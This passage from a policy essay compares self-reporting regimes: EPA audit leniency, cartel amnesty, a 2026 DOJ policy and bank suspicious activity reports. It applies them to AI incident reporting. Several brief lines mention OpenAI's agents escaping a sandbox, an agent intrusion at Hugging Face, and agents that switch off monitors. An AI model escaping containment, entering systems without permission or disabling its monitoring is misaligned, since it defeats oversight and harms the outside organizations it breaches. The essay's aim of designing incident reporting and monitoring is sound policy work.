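New owners get easier terms. National Law Review notes that violations from before the purchase don't count toward the limit on repeat violations, and EPA (2021) covers a separate approach for new owners that dates from 2008. This makes sense, because a buyer has less to be ashamed of when it reports its predecessor's violations. Uber's new chief executive was in a similar position when he disclosed the breach that previous management had hidden.

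Pfaff and Sanchirico show why forgiving only the gravity part favours some violations over others. If gravity makes up a share x of the fine, a firm that reports pays the remaining 1 − x, while a firm that stays silent pays the whole fine with probability p. Reporting is cheaper when

x > 1 − p.

A firm's decision to report depends on its chance of detection and the share of the fine that is for gravity (the seriousness of the violation), not on the fine's total size. With a 10% chance of detection, a firm reports only if gravity makes up more than 90% of the fine. The telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, owed $52,264 for its economic gain and $2.38 million for gravity, or 98% of the total. It had reason to report even if its chance of detection was only a little over 2%. A factory that had saved a lot of money by not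 treating its waste water might owe half its fine for those savings, and would report only if it thought detection more likely than not.

### Mostly paperwork

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites, and the EPA presented this as a success. To see what the violations were, Pfaff and Sanchirico coded 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, and compared them with the cases the EPA had found by its usual methods.

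| | Audit Policy | Usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount for reporting | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases |

A paperwork violation can matter, because firefighters need to know which buildings contain acid. So Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines, as a rough measure of severity, and found that the self-reported violations were still milder. In the smaller number of cases that went to court, the average fine was $527,236.

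A few huge cases dominate the count of violations. GTE's case alone included 511 violations involving its batteries, at 229 sites. But even when each case counts only once, reporting failures make up more than 70% of the Audit Policy cases.

The policy's conditions explain part of the result, because they excluded violations that did serious harm. They can't explain all of it, since many illegal discharges presumably do no serious harm and would have qualified. The structure of the discount probably matters more. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the two parts of the fine in only seven cases besides GTE's, and in five of them the economic gain made up 2% or less of the total. They also suggest that neighbours or environmental groups could use a disclosed emission in a lawsuit, whereas a corrected reporting failure would generally give them no case.

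Companies may also have confessed to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. The data can't test this directly or show how many companies found a serious violation, repaired it and said nothing. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that such a repair might count as a success for the regulator. They suggest that the EPA could encourage it without requiring disclosure by reducing the fine whenever a firm's own audit helped the agency detect a violation. For instance, if audit records raise the chance of detection from 10% to 25%, cutting a $10 million fine to $4 million keeps the expected fine at $1 million, so the added risk of detection doesn't discourage the firm from auditing itself.

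According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the number of companies reporting their own violations to the EPA peaked in 2005 and then fell substantially for two years. The agency had also acknowledged that many of the reports concerned minor paperwork. In August 2008 it announced two initiatives to reverse the fall and bring in more reports of violations that were causing real damage.

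### Inspections, reports and later behaviour

If the theory is right, companies that expect an inspection should be more likely to report themselves. Short and Toffel found that facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to use the Audit Policy if they had recently undergone an inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for a compliance campaign. Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, found that hazardous waste facilities were also more likely to report themselves if inspectors visited them often. Not every study has found this link. Inspectors may also visit the facilities with the most violations to report, so the effect of inspections may not explain all of it.

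Toffel and Short then asked, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), whether facilities that reported themselves went on to pollute less. They compared 688 facilities that had used the Audit Policy with about 19,300 that hadn't. They matched each of the 688 to facilities in the same industry with the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. They followed both groups for up to five years and measured pollution by releases of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank.

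| Change after self-reporting, relative to matched facilities | Accidental releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Facilities with a clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Facilities with recent violations | No clear change | No clear change |

Releases fell by about 0.35 per facility per year, from an average of 1.7. The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), also reports that companies that disclosed violations improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention away from them.

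Matching makes the comparison much fairer but can't remove every difference. For example, a factory might hire a better environmental manager who both reports old violations and repairs the tanks. The manager, not the report, would have caused the improvement. That distinction may not matter to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because either way the report is a sign that the facility is getting better.

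Stafford also found that self-reporters faced fewer later inspections, but facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. If that is right, a company hiding a serious violation could strategically report a minor one to reduce its inspections. The two studies covered different environmental laws, which may explain why their results differ. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a report would make her less suspicious of a firm, while another said a firm that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

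American states went further than the EPA, and their laws give the best evidence on how much leniency is too much. Some kept audit documents out of court, some gave limited immunity for violations that companies reported, and some gave sweeping immunity. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across the states from 1989 to 2003 and found that protecting audit documents and granting limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging audits, but that sweeping immunity increased it. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's formula, because once r falls well below ps, a company still has a reason to report but less reason to avoid the violation.

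### Why cartels race to confess

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up customers, and each member can expose the rest. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has guaranteed that the first member to confess before an investigation begins, along with its cooperating employees, will escape prosecution. A company can also qualify after an investigation has started, but only one company per cartel can get leniency.

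Limiting the reward to the first company creates a race to confess. Suppose two companies each expect another $30 million in profit from their cartel. If neither confesses, each has a 10% chance of getting caught and fined $100 million.

- If both stay silent, each loses $13 million on average (10% of the fine and the lost profit).
- A company that confesses alone pays no fine but loses its $30 million in profit.
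- A company that stays silent while its partner confesses loses $130 million.
- If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses $80 million on average.

A company that completely trusts its partner stays silent. But confessing becomes cheaper once it thinks there is more than about a 25% chance that its partner will confess, and each company knows that the other is making the same calculation. The pressure to confess first depends on denying latecomers the same deal. Otherwise, a company could safely wait until its partner confessed and then do likewise, losing only $30 million.

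Laboratory evidence supports the idea that reduced penalties encourage self-reporting. In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier had groups of participants choose whether to harm others for gain and then whether to report themselves. When those who reported early got lower penalties, participants rushed to report first, an effect they call a "race-to-the-courthouse."

The 1993 reform offers a test, but nobody can count hidden cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) therefore tracked how many cartels the US authorities uncovered over two decades. If leniency makes detection easier, discoveries should jump soon after the reform. If it also discourages companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both changes, and the model that best fitted them implied that leniency had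 raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the formation of new cartels by 59%.

These effects are large, and their exact size depends on the model. The reform applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and prosecutors were also pursuing international cartels more aggressively in the 1990s. Still, increased enforcement alone would explain the rise in discoveries better than the later fall.

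Confession became less attractive as victims' lawsuits grew more expensive. Across the authorities that the OECD tracks, leniency applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020. If customers in the example above also recovered $60 million from each company after any exposure, a company would confess only if it saw at least a 59% chance that its partner would, compared with 25% before. Since 2004, US law has let a successful leniency applicant that helps the victims pay only the actual damage from its own sales, instead of three times the damage done by the whole cartel. A 2014 EU directive also limits the liability of companies that receive immunity. Neither law eliminates the cost of lawsuits, and a confession in one country can lead to claims in several others. Lawsuits may not explain the whole decline in applications, since successful enforcement could also have left fewer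 cartels to confess.

### The Justice Department's offer to other companies

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide policy on corporate self-reporting. Cartel cases stay under a separate programme. For other crimes, the department promises not to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as pervasive misconduct or repeat offending. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a company that qualifies pays no penalty and gets no outside monitor, and prosecutors can choose to be equally lenient in aggravated cases. A company that narrowly misses the conditions can still get a reduced fine.

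The company must still give up its profits from the crime, as National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains. The EPA similarly forgives the punishment but not the economic gain.

A company generally has to report misconduct before the department learns of it another way. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes an exception for cases involving whistleblowers, and the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory says the timing rules for those cases increase the pressure to investigate and disclose quickly. The exception lets a company investigate an internal complaint without automatically losing leniency if the employee also goes to the government. If the time allowed were too long, though, companies could wait to see whether the employee did so.

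The first company to benefit was Balt SAS, a French medical device maker (named by Haynes Boone). Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that the department declined to prosecute Balt a little over a week after releasing the policy. Balt must have come forward before the policy existed, so its case is weak evidence on whether the new terms lead more companies to report themselves.

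The department does not appear to have published a total of self-reports under the policy, and a total would be hard to interpret. Twenty decisions not to prosecute could represent half of the companies with something to report or 1% of them. A rising number would be as ambiguous as a rise in aviation reports, and could also mean that prosecutors had become easier to satisfy. Better evidence would include how long each company's misconduct had lasted, whether the government had already received a tip, and what happened to companies that stayed silent and got caught. If prosecutors rarely catch companies that stay silent, the offer of a reduced penalty gives them little reason to report.

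Some economists think offers this generous do harm. In *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer argue that a company run for its shareholders will report misconduct only if doing so is profitable, and that the discount needed to make it profitable can make the misconduct more attractive. The company also chooses when to report, so it could keep the profits from a fraud for as long as detection seems unlikely, then confess when a journalist starts asking questions. If it hands over those profits and pays no penalty, it ends up roughly where it would have been without the fraud, and if nobody ever asks, it keeps the money. A rule that requires prompt reporting limits this strategy only if prosecutors can establish when the company first knew of the fraud.

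Admati and colleagues prefer mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programmes and properly audited reporting duties, because these raise the chance of detection without lowering the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell would answer that a discount doesn't weaken deterrence as long as the penalty for companies that report themselves (r) stays close to the chance of detection multiplied by the full penalty (ps). A complete waiver doesn't meet that condition when the chance of detection is substantial.

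In a model by Masaki Iwasaki, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, moderate leniency deters crime best when managers commit it and the board decides whether to investigate. Suppose a manager would lose $1 million on her shares if the company paid the full fine. If the crime came out, she would also face a 5% chance of a prosecution that would cost her $5 million.

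| Company's fine if it reports | Chance the crime comes out | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine, so the board doesn't investigate | 10% | $125,000 |
| Half the fine, so the board investigates | 60% | $450,000 |
| No fine, so the board investigates | 60% | $150,000 |

Halving the fine more than triples the manager's expected loss, because the board now has a reason to investigate. Waiving the rest of the fine does not increase detection further in this example, but it protects the value of her shares, so most of the added deterrence disappears. Prosecuting managers more often would reduce the problem, but Iwasaki notes that cases against senior executives are hard to prove.

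### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Companies gain little from leniency when the penalty is small, as it often is in AI law. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that California will discover a breach of its safety framework, a complete waiver of SB 53's maximum fine is worth $100,000 to it on average. At the same chance of detection, a waiver in the EU would be worth up to €60 million to a developer with €20 billion in turnover, because the maximum fine is €600 million. Neither government can waive the claims of the developer's victims, and as the cartel example shows, those claims can outweigh the reduction in the fine.

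The benefit of earlier repair also applies to AI, and may be larger than for a leaking tank. For example, other organizations running the service that OpenAI's agents exploited to escape their sandbox could have fixed the flaw once they knew about it. But a regulator would have difficulty deciding whether an AI developer had earned a reduced penalty. The EPA can ask a factory to correct a violation within 60 days and then check the tank, whereas an AI developer can close one hole in a sandbox in that time without knowing how to stop its models from looking for the next.

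A lone developer also has no co-conspirator who might confess first. A victim can create some of the same time pressure, as Hugging Face did for OpenAI, if leniency ends once the victim has told the authorities who was responsible. Kaplow and Shavell say the penalty discount should be large while investigators have little evidence and shrink as they gather more. In a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim knows about an attack but not whose agents carried it out, an early confession would save investigators the whole search for the developer responsible.

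Pressure from a victim is weaker in one respect than pressure inside a cartel, where each member has more reason to confess the more it expects the others to. A victim will complain whatever the developer does, so suspicion doesn't build in the same way. Many victims also never learn that anything happened, and some incidents have no outside victim.

Employees know about many of those incidents, so they are the closest thing a developer has to fellow cartel members. Suppose reporting before an employee does would save the company $5 million, and there is a 2% chance each week that someone talks. Every week of delay then costs the company $100,000 on average. Some of those employees may have helped to hide the incident and fear punishment themselves. Angelucci and Han examine whether authorities should reduce sanctions when employees report misconduct they took part in, and note that such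 schemes are rare. One that covered only the first employee to come forward could set colleagues racing each other as well as the company. (The aviation waiver creates no such race, because it isn't limited to the first pilot to report.)

Outside evaluators could add to the pressure to self-report if they must tell a regulator what they find, because the developer would then have reason to report first. If the contract instead lets the developer keep the findings confidential, hiring an evaluator barely changes what the developer risks by staying silent.

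A regulator that copied the Audit Policy's terms would probably still receive mostly reports of minor violations, such as a safety document published late. The policy excludes violations that did serious harm or created a serious danger, which for AI could include many of the losses of control that regulators most want to hear about. Any safe harbour for AI developers that covered these incidents would bring in more valuable reports, but it would also forgive the conduct that most needs deterring. Kaplow and Shavell's formula suggests reducing the fine for such incidents without waiving it, which is possible only if the original fine is large.

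## Suspicious activity reports by banks

Since 1996, American banks have had to send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. Banks mostly report wrongdoing by their customers, unlike companies that confess to their own pollution or price fixing. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

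Defensive over-reporting also appeared in data breach notifications and companies' early cyber filings, but bank reports have the longest record and the most developed theory. According to that theory, a large enough fine produces so many reports that investigators learn nothing from them. The evidence supports a milder conclusion, that most reports probably never help an investigation but that together they have some value.

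### Why a bank files when in doubt

In the mid-2000s, regulators fined Riggs Bank $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million for failing to report suspicious activity. Filing a useless report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, by FinCEN's estimate. Takáts (2006) gives both sets of figures in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* and adds that nobody fines a bank for reporting a legal transaction.

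Federal law also generally shields a bank from customers' lawsuits over its reports. Customers rarely learn of the reports because banks are not allowed to reveal that they exist (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). In the first section's terms, disclosure does a bank almost no harm (D is close to zero), so even a tiny chance of a fine makes filing worthwhile. Disclosure may harm the customer more. Banks have wrongly reported customers for money laundering, including Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader.

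### How too many reports can hide the important ones

In a 2011 paper in a law and economics journal, Takáts modelled a bank and a government agency. The bank pays to monitor transactions, gets an imperfect signal about each one, and decides whether to file a report. The agency sees whether the bank filed, but not how suspicious the bank found the transaction, and decides how hard to investigate. If it uncovers money laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

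Suppose 1,000 transfers include 10 that launder money. Monitoring flags nine of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 legal transfers. If the bank reports only the 108 flagged transfers, one report in 12 concerns real laundering. The agency investigates half of the reported transfers and fewer than 1% of the others. Its 60 investigations uncover 4.5 cases of laundering on average.

If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the agency can't tell which ones the bank found suspicious. It spreads the same 60 investigations evenly and uncovers 0.6 cases on average, the same as if the bank had reported nothing.

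The size of the fine determines whether the bank monitors transfers and how many it reports. An unflagged transfer has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and the agency has about a 0.7% chance of investigating it. The bank therefore faces a 1 in 133,000 chance of a fine for not reporting it. If a report costs $100, the bank gains by filing one on every transfer once the fine exceeds about $13.3 million. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, the bank prefers not to monitor unless the fine is at least about $340,000.

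| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or very low | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 0.6 |
| About $340,000 to $13.3 million | Reports flagged transfers | 108 | 4.5 |
| Above $13.3 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 0.6 |

Real banks have many degrees of suspicion, so their reports would lose value gradually rather than all at once. But the model explains how a larger fine can reduce what investigators learn, even though it never lowers the number of reports.

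Better detection can have the same effect. If the agency investigated unreported transfers twice as often, the fine that triggers blanket reporting would halve, to about $6.6 million. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, which already raises banks' risk of being fined. He thought Congress was wrong to raise fines after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

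### Lower fines or a fee for each report

Takáts's first remedy is to reduce fines until banks stop reporting transactions they don't find suspicious. He also suggests a period without fines for banks with a good reporting record. But a regulator doesn't know which fines are in the useful range, and the range differs between banks. If fines are too low, banks stop monitoring. Takáts also assumes that banks are honest informants who dislike paperwork, but some bank employees take bribes from launderers, and lower fines would give banks less reason to catch these employees.

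His other remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report, because each one dilutes the value of the others. In the example, a $100 fee doubles the cost of filing, and the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything rises to about $26.5 million. Banks would object to paying to file reports. Takáts answers that the government could return the money to the industry, although some banks would still gain at others' expense. The refund would have to depend on something other than the number of reports, such as a bank's size, or it would cancel the incentive to file fewer.

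A fee also makes monitoring less attractive, because a bank that looks for suspicious transfers will find some and have to pay to report them. In the example, the smallest fine that gets the bank to monitor rises from about $340,000 to $520,000. The fee is also the same for useful and useless reports, so it could discourage a bank from reporting a small oddity that would have mattered when combined with other banks' reports.

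### Reports rose while prosecutions fell

Takáts tested the model on American figures from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

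This fits the model, but it's weak evidence that the reports caused the decline. There was no comparison group, and prosecutors' priorities changed after 2001. Counting only money-laundering cases also misses many of the cases that the reports lead to. *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) found that 87.6% of the new criminal proceedings that such reports prompted concerned other crimes, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion.

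### Italian banks after an inspection

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test, using data on 736 Italian banks from 2012 and 2013. The authorities inspected 325 of them. The paper compares each inspected bank's reports before and after the inspection with those of similar banks that were not inspected. If pressure makes banks report transactions without good reason for suspicion, the extra reports should be of lower quality than the earlier ones.

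Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports, or 3.6 more per quarter. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk in each from 0 to 5. Low-rated reports increased by about 1.6 per quarter and high-rated ones by about 1.7, so the share of high-risk reports didn't clearly change. The later journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports and also finds that some of the additional reports were useful.

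Nearly all of the effect came from banks that received a reprimand, sanction or other disciplinary action. Banks that passed their inspection showed no clear change. This suggests that inspectors found banks that had been reporting too little and got them to report more.

Banks also rate their own reports. After an inspection, they rated about 7 percentage points more of them as high-risk, but the intelligence unit's ratings showed no such improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks either believed they had become better at spotting risk or wanted to give that impression.

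The study has limits. Inspectors didn't choose banks at random, and matching can't remove every difference between the inspected banks and the others. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections and includes the intelligence unit that rated the reports. Most importantly, the average bank in the sample filed only 20 reports a quarter. The study shows that more pressure can improve reporting by banks that file little, but it doesn't rule out that pressure leads banks that already file a great deal to file needless reports.

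American banks are much closer to that situation. The ten largest filers sent about 45% of all reports in the year to September 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). Each filer therefore sent an average of about 580 reports a day.

### How many reports investigators use

American filings are still growing, though more slowly than when Takáts wrote. The total rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total for calendar 2025, 4.1 million, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million. The difference between fiscal and calendar years can't explain a gap that large, but both counts show growth.

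Nobody knows what share of these reports investigators use. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect the data. The available figures measure different things:

- Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the database of bank filings in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. About 10% of their new investigations began with a suspicious activity report.
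- The FBI counted about 20,100 suspicious activity reports that included subjects of its investigations in five crime programmes that year. That equals 0.4% of the reports filed.
- Government users made 63.9 million searches of the database, 96% of them through agencies' own computer systems.
- In a GAO survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used bank filings in investigations between 2015 and 2018 (GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020)).

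The FBI's 0.4% figure is too low for the government as a whole, because it covers one agency and leaves out reports that will matter in later years. The number of searches overstates use, since a search may find nothing and a computer can run thousands without anyone reading the results. FinCEN also reports that about 90% of the users who answered a survey find the data valuable, but warns that few people responded.

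Together, the figures suggest that only a small share of reports ever matters to a case, but that investigators would be much worse off without the database. Takáts's model treats reports as tips about where the agency should look, but investigators more often seem to start with a suspect and then search for reports about that person. A million irrelevant reports about other people make it harder to find a new suspect but hardly affect a search for a name. Some reports that looked pointless when the bank filed them may also prove useful years later.

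### TD Bank's missing reports

The largest penalty in this field went to TD Bank, which had done too little to look for suspicious activity. In October 2024 it agreed to pay $1.3 billion to FinCEN and over $1.8 billion to resolve a Justice Department investigation, according to Fortune (2024). It became the first bank in the country to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering.

TD Bank did not monitor more than 90% of its transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, according to a legal filing quoted by WSVN, a Florida television station. Three criminal networks moved over $670 million through its accounts. Employees accepted gift cards worth more than $57,000 to process one network's cash. Tellers filed false or misleading reports in exchange for such bribes, according to U.S. Treasury (2024) remarks on the case. FinCEN found that the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion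 in suspicious transactions. Many of the reports it did file were so inaccurate that they misled investigators, according to America's Credit Unions' *TD Bank to Pay Record $3 Billion for BSA/AML Violations*.

The $3 billion penalty covered more than nondisclosure. According to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus*, one guilty plea concerned the bank's inadequate monitoring programme and another its inaccurate reports of cash transactions.

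TD had already paid FinCEN $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme. That penalty evidently didn't persuade it to monitor transactions properly, while other banks were filing reports as a precaution.

The 2024 penalty against TD could lead cautious banks to file even more reports. If a bank's lawyers think that omitting one doubtful report adds even a one in 10 million chance of a $3 billion penalty, filing it is worth $300 to the bank. But regulators punished TD for systematic failures that lasted years, and a bank with good monitoring doesn't risk a penalty anywhere near that size over a single report. Filings also don't seem to have surged since the penalty. The total rose by about 2% in the fiscal year that began in October 2024, and reports by banks and credit unions rose by 7.7% in calendar 2025, which increased fraud might explain.

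### The Treasury tries to reduce needless reports

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and many had also been filing suspicious activity reports on customers just because their transactions came close to that amount. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), the guidance says banks don't have to do this unless they have reason to suspect a crime, such as a customer splitting up deposits to avoid the cash report. Banks also don't have to separately review whether activity they have already reported is continuing, or document a decision not to file (RegAlert's summary).

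Dropping the paperwork for decisions not to file works a little like Takáts's fee. If documenting such a decision takes an hour and filing a report takes two, filing takes the bank only one hour more than not filing. Without the documentation, it takes two hours more. But dropping the paperwork leaves examiners less to check than Europe's data-breach rule does, which still requires such records. Some banks may keep writing down their reasons anyway, as a defence in case a customer turns out to be a criminal.

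The guidance didn't change the law or the fines. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change. If a bank has set up an effective programme, regulators would generally act against it only for a "significant or systemic" failure to maintain that programme. *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (JD Supra, 2026) notes that FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks can't detect and report every illicit transaction. The proposal comes close to Takáts's first remedy, since it would lower the expected fine for one missed report while keeping large fines for a bank like TD. It was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

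Unger and van Waarden, cited by Gara and colleagues, found that when the Netherlands and the United States gave banks more discretion over what to report, Dutch reports became more informative, while American reports only became more numerous. They linked the American result to the country's preference for harsh sanctions over persuasion.

### Can software sort the reports?

Takáts assumed that the agency learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real reports contain names, amounts and a written description, so software may be able to partly infer from the text how suspicious the bank was. Italy's financial intelligence unit already rates every report using both an algorithm and its analysts' judgement.

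Suppose the bank in the earlier example reports all 1,000 transfers, and software sorts them as accurately as the bank's own monitoring did. The agency again uncovers 4.5 cases, and the extra reports do little harm beyond the cost of filing. If the software classifies only 70% of transfers correctly, the agency uncovers about one case, more than 0.6 but far fewer than 4.5. Automated analysis can let an agency use more reports than the model allows, but how many more depends on what the banks write. Software can't identify a suspicion that a vague report leaves out, and false reports like TD's could lead it to wrong results.

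FinCEN does not appear to have published a test of how well software identifies the reports that lead to cases. Even with good software, people still have to interview witnesses and bring prosecutions, so an agency with staff for 60 investigations must still choose which 60 to pursue.

Banks can automate reporting too. Takáts warned that technology would encourage crying wolf by making reports cheaper to file. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank in the example would report everything once the fine reached $1.3 million, down from $13.3 million.

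## Designing reporting rules for AI incidents and AI use

A government can collect millions of reports without knowing how many are useful, as has happened with banks. Most governments could still avoid that problem with AI, because they have few reporting rules or none. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents, and 78 gaps where it had looked for such a provision. Only two of Australia's 45 provisions on governing AI dealt with incident reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

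### Who must report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, proposes mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to report and gives the public a channel to do so.

The proposal rests mostly on experience in other fields, such as cybersecurity and medical devices. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of American reporting systems and recommends the same combination. The two papers have several authors in common, so their agreement is not independent support.

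*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share may well be higher for harms such as bad medical advice, which would be hard for a developer's monitors to recognize. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares AI with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres each see part of the harm.

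If only developers must report incidents, they have a reason to leave detection to their customers. Voluntary reports reduce this problem because a user's complaint can expose an incident the developer left out. The main objection to voluntary reports is their volume, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which would also let AI agents file reports, calls for filters against large numbers of spurious reports.

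### The threshold

According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology propose requiring companies to report all AI incidents, whatever their severity, as well as near misses. Small harms can add up, and regulators learn of problems too late if they hear only about disasters.

Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow set of harms and widen it as reports come in, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have made important reports hard to find among the rest. Legislators expanded California's data-breach law this way, repeatedly adding new kinds of data.

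A narrow rule can also leave out the failures that matter most in a particular industry. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue that India's telecoms law should require reports of high-risk AI failures. They point out that the EU's threshold of "serious and irreversible disruption" would miss a phone network that slowly gets worse as its AI model drifts, or one that serves some customers worse than others.

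Severity thresholds are also open to argument, so a company can avoid reporting or report defensively. A better starting point for AI agents may be a short list of observable events, such as an agent entering another organization's system without permission or switching off a monitor. These resemble the air bag criterion for car crashes and would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion without requiring anyone to estimate the damage. But any such list will become outdated, so the regulator needs the power to revise it.

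The rule also has to define what counts as a single incident. If one fault causes 10,000 users to get the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer might have to file one report or 10,000, and the total fine could vary by the same factor if it is charged per violation. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. One report per fault, with a count of the people affected, would probably give a regulator enough information to act.

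### The trigger and the capacity to know

A duty to report an incident only after the company confirms it encourages slow investigations. Starting the duty when the company receives information from any source, as American rules for reporting car crashes do, removes that incentive, but the company can still avoid receiving the information.

A duty to maintain the means to detect each kind of reportable event would close this gap. A company that lacked them would break the rule even if nothing had gone wrong. The recommendation that cars automatically notify their makers of crashes follows the same reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues come close to this idea for AI when they write that accurate reporting requires organizations to be "equipped to monitor for the reportable event".

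For a company that runs AI agents, such a duty could require:

- a record of the tools each agent used, what it wrote to its memory and what tasks it passed to other agents
- an alert when an agent contacts a system outside its permitted list, and a person who must review the alert within a fixed time
- an address where outsiders can complain, with a log of what they sent.

EU law already requires logs for high-risk systems, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the law doesn't specify any of the items in the first bullet. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short to trace an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

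Monitoring has drawbacks besides the price of the software. Logs can contain users' private conversations, and staff who receive too many alerts start to ignore them. A regulator also has to decide what monitoring is adequate, and companies may do only what it lists. The duty to monitor has to fall on whoever runs the system, because a developer that lets people download its model can't watch what the copies do.

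### The deadline

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A short deadline gets a warning out while others can still act on it, but it also means some people must report before they know what happened, and it gives companies an excuse to leave things out.

Reporting in stages deals with much of this. Under the European Commission's template, a company first reports only what went wrong and the likely cause, then gives the definitive cause in a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions like these may produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows. Unlike Cruise's first crash report, an early report should also have to state what the company doesn't yet know, so that the company can't pass off an omission as uncertainty.

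Longer forms give the recipient more detail for deciding what is urgent, but make people less likely to file. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Their own form requires six fields and shows others only when relevant.

As with late injury reports, the fine for reporting late should stay well below the fine for never reporting, though it could rise with each week of delay.

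### Who sees the report

Publishing reports lets outsiders check them but makes each one more damaging to the company. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explained that sharing an incident hurts the company that does it and benefits everyone else. At the time, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, was building a public database of AI incidents. Wei and Heim report that most of that database's top contributors come from civil society. Evidently, few companies have chosen to contribute voluntarily.

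Several groups therefore propose a confidential or anonymized database.

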